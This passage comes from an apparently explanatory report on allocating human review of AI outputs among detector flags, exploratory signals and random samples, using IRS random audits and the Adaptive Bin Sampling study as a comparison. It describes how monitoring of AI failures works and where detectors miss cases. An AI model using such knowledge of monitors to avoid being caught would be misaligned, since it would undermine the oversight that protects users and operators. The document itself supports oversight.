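3. Read the next 100 outputs from the signal with the highest score, the negative margins. If they contain no failures, that signal's score falls to 3/200, or 1.5%.
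4. Read the last 100 from the signal that now has the highest score, the complaints.
5. The next month, halve all the old counts and start again at step 1.

Adding 1 to the number of failures favors a signal while people have read few of its outputs. Halving the old counts lets the rule adapt when the model or its users change.

The 100 reviews that every signal gets each month are important because so few serious failures are found in a month. Even if 1% of the outputs a signal selects are serious failures, there is a 37% chance that 100 reviews will find none. After three months, that chance falls to 5%. The company could also find out sooner which signals work by counting milder failures of the same kind.

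### How the US tax authority uses random audits

The US Internal Revenue Service has long combined targeted audits with random ones. Its operational audits aim to collect unpaid tax. A scoring system called the Discriminant Function helps choose them by estimating how likely an audit is to significantly change the tax owed. Its research audits examine a stratified random sample of about 15,000 returns a year almost line by line, according to Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*.

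The IRS trains DIF only on the research audits, so the training data can include errors in returns that DIF currently scores low. The IRS also uses these audits to estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and what they pay on time, which it projected at $696 billion for 2022.

But research audits take staff time and burden people who have done nothing wrong, so Henderson and colleagues tested whether one set of audits could both recover unpaid tax and estimate its total. They used research audits from 2006 to 2014 as a test population. For each year, they used a selection rule to choose 600 of more than 10,000 returns, supplied it with the results a year later and estimated the average adjustment across all returns.

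Adaptive Bin Sampling starts with a model that predicts how much tax each audit would recover. The method can select some of the returns with the highest predictions outright, and it groups returns with similar predictions. It then repeatedly picks a group at random, favoring groups with high predictions, and picks a random return from that group. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator corrects for the unequal chances of selection. One setting controls how strongly the method favors high predictions. Favoring them more raises revenue but makes the estimate less precise.

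| Selection rule | Tax recovered | Bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimates | Audits with no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions, with 10% random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, best for revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, more precise | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
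| Random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

(The spread is the standard deviation of the estimates across 20 repetitions, and "no change" means an adjustment of less than $200.)

Adaptive Bin Sampling recovered more than three times as much tax as random audits, and its estimates had almost no bias. But the estimates varied so much that they were usually further from the truth than those from a rule that audits the highest predictions and picks 10% of audits at random. The typical error, which combines bias and spread, was 25% to 31% for Adaptive Bin Sampling and about 10% for the other rule. Henderson and colleagues still prefer their method because public agencies often need estimates guaranteed to be unbiased, which the other rule can't provide.

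An AI company shouldn't expect to get both benefits so easily. Even random audits found an adjustment of $200 or more 47% of the time, and serious failures in the running example are about 4,700 times rarer. At that rate, the most precise stratified sample described earlier contained few failures and still gave a poor estimate.

The IRS has since used AI to choose its research audits. In the 2019 filing season, it selected 4,000 returns with AI and another 4,000 in the traditional way, and the next year it used AI to select all of the roughly 1,500 returns, according to FedScoop's *IRS dinged by GAO for subpar documentation of AI audit models*. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that an AI application the IRS developed for research audits now also helps select risk-based audits in two other units.

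Random audits still miss errors that the auditors don't notice. The IRS adjusts for this statistically, which raises its estimate of the tax that individuals underreport from $145 billion to $278 billion a year, according to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024). GAO recommended that the IRS investigate why auditors miss so much. An AI company could base its own adjustment on the share of planted failures that its reviewers miss.

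Recent staff cuts at the IRS show how a smaller audit budget can weaken the selection of future audits. The agency lost about 27% of its staff in fiscal year 2025, and its audit revenue fell from roughly $10 billion to $6.5 billion (The Fiscal Times, *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump's Staffing Cuts*, 2026). IRS officials told GAO that fewer audits will also mean less data for training the models that select returns, including when new tax laws change how people behave. One official thought the agency might not use a selection model at all, because it may have nobody left to audit the returns.

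### One way to divide 2,000 reviews

Suppose the company has the detector from the earlier threshold example, which catches 90% of serious failures at a 5% false-positive rate. It could divide its monthly budget like this:

| Part of the budget | Reviews | Serious failures found | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top flags | 1,200 | 214 | How precise the top flags are |
| Rotating signals | 500 | 5 | Kinds of failure the detector misses, if a signal picks them up |
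| Random choice | 300 | 0.03 | Common problems of any kind |

The second row is based on the assumption that 1% of the outputs selected using the signals are serious failures, a lift of 100. If the lift were 20, people would find only one serious failure a month among those outputs.

The 300 random reviews will almost never find a serious failure, and even if they find none, there could still be up to 100,000 a month. But they have a 95% chance of including at least one case of any problem that affects 1% of outputs, and a 78% chance of including at least one of the 50,000 outputs with the invented quotations described earlier. Over a year, they add up to 3,600, enough to estimate the rates of milder faults.

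If the company used all 2,000 reviews on top flags, it would find 258 serious failures a month instead of 219. When it explores, the company therefore finds about 39 fewer a month, so exploring is worthwhile only if it leads to something the detector misses.

For example, suppose half of the 200 backup failures are among the 10,000 outputs with the oddest tool sequences. The 100 reviews for that signal then have a 63% chance of finding at least one. Once reviewers find one, the company can find others in its logs and train the detector on them. If the detector learns to catch these failures as well as it catches others, about 40 of them will appear among the top flags each month, which would make up for the reviews used for exploring.

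Reviewers should use the priority score to decide which of the top flags to read first. The company can also choose signals that focus on agents able to do the most damage, such as those that can delete data or make payments.

### When to change the division

**A new model.** The detector learned from the old model's failures, so the company should explore more after releasing a new one. For a month, it could raise the random part from 300 reviews to 1,000 and cut the top flags from 1,200 to 500. The chance of catching a problem that affects 0.3% of outputs would rise from 59% to 95%. But if the detector still works as well as before, the company would find about 67 fewer serious failures among the top flags. Husain and Shankar also recommend starting with exploration and relying more on targeted signals as a team learns about its data.

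When people find a new kind of failure, they should look for similar cases at once instead of waiting for the next month's allocation. A few hundred reviews of similar outputs can show how widespread the problem is and provide examples for the detector. Husain and Shankar describe a setup where a coding agent watches for each new label, updates a list of failure types and looks for more cases. Once the detector can find the new kind reliably, the company can return those reviews to exploring.

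**When flags yield fewer failures.** In the running example, about 5.5% of the flags ranked between 1,200 and 2,000 are serious failures, compared with 1% of the outputs chosen by the signals. If the failure rate among the lowest-ranked flags that people read falls below 1%, the signals become the better choice, even without counting what the company might learn from them. But the company should first find out why the rate fell. The model may have improved, its failures may have changed in ways the detector doesn't recognize, or reviewers may be missing more of them. If reviewers still catch planted failures as often as before, inattention is probably not the cause, and the company should move reviews from the top flags to the signals and the random sample.
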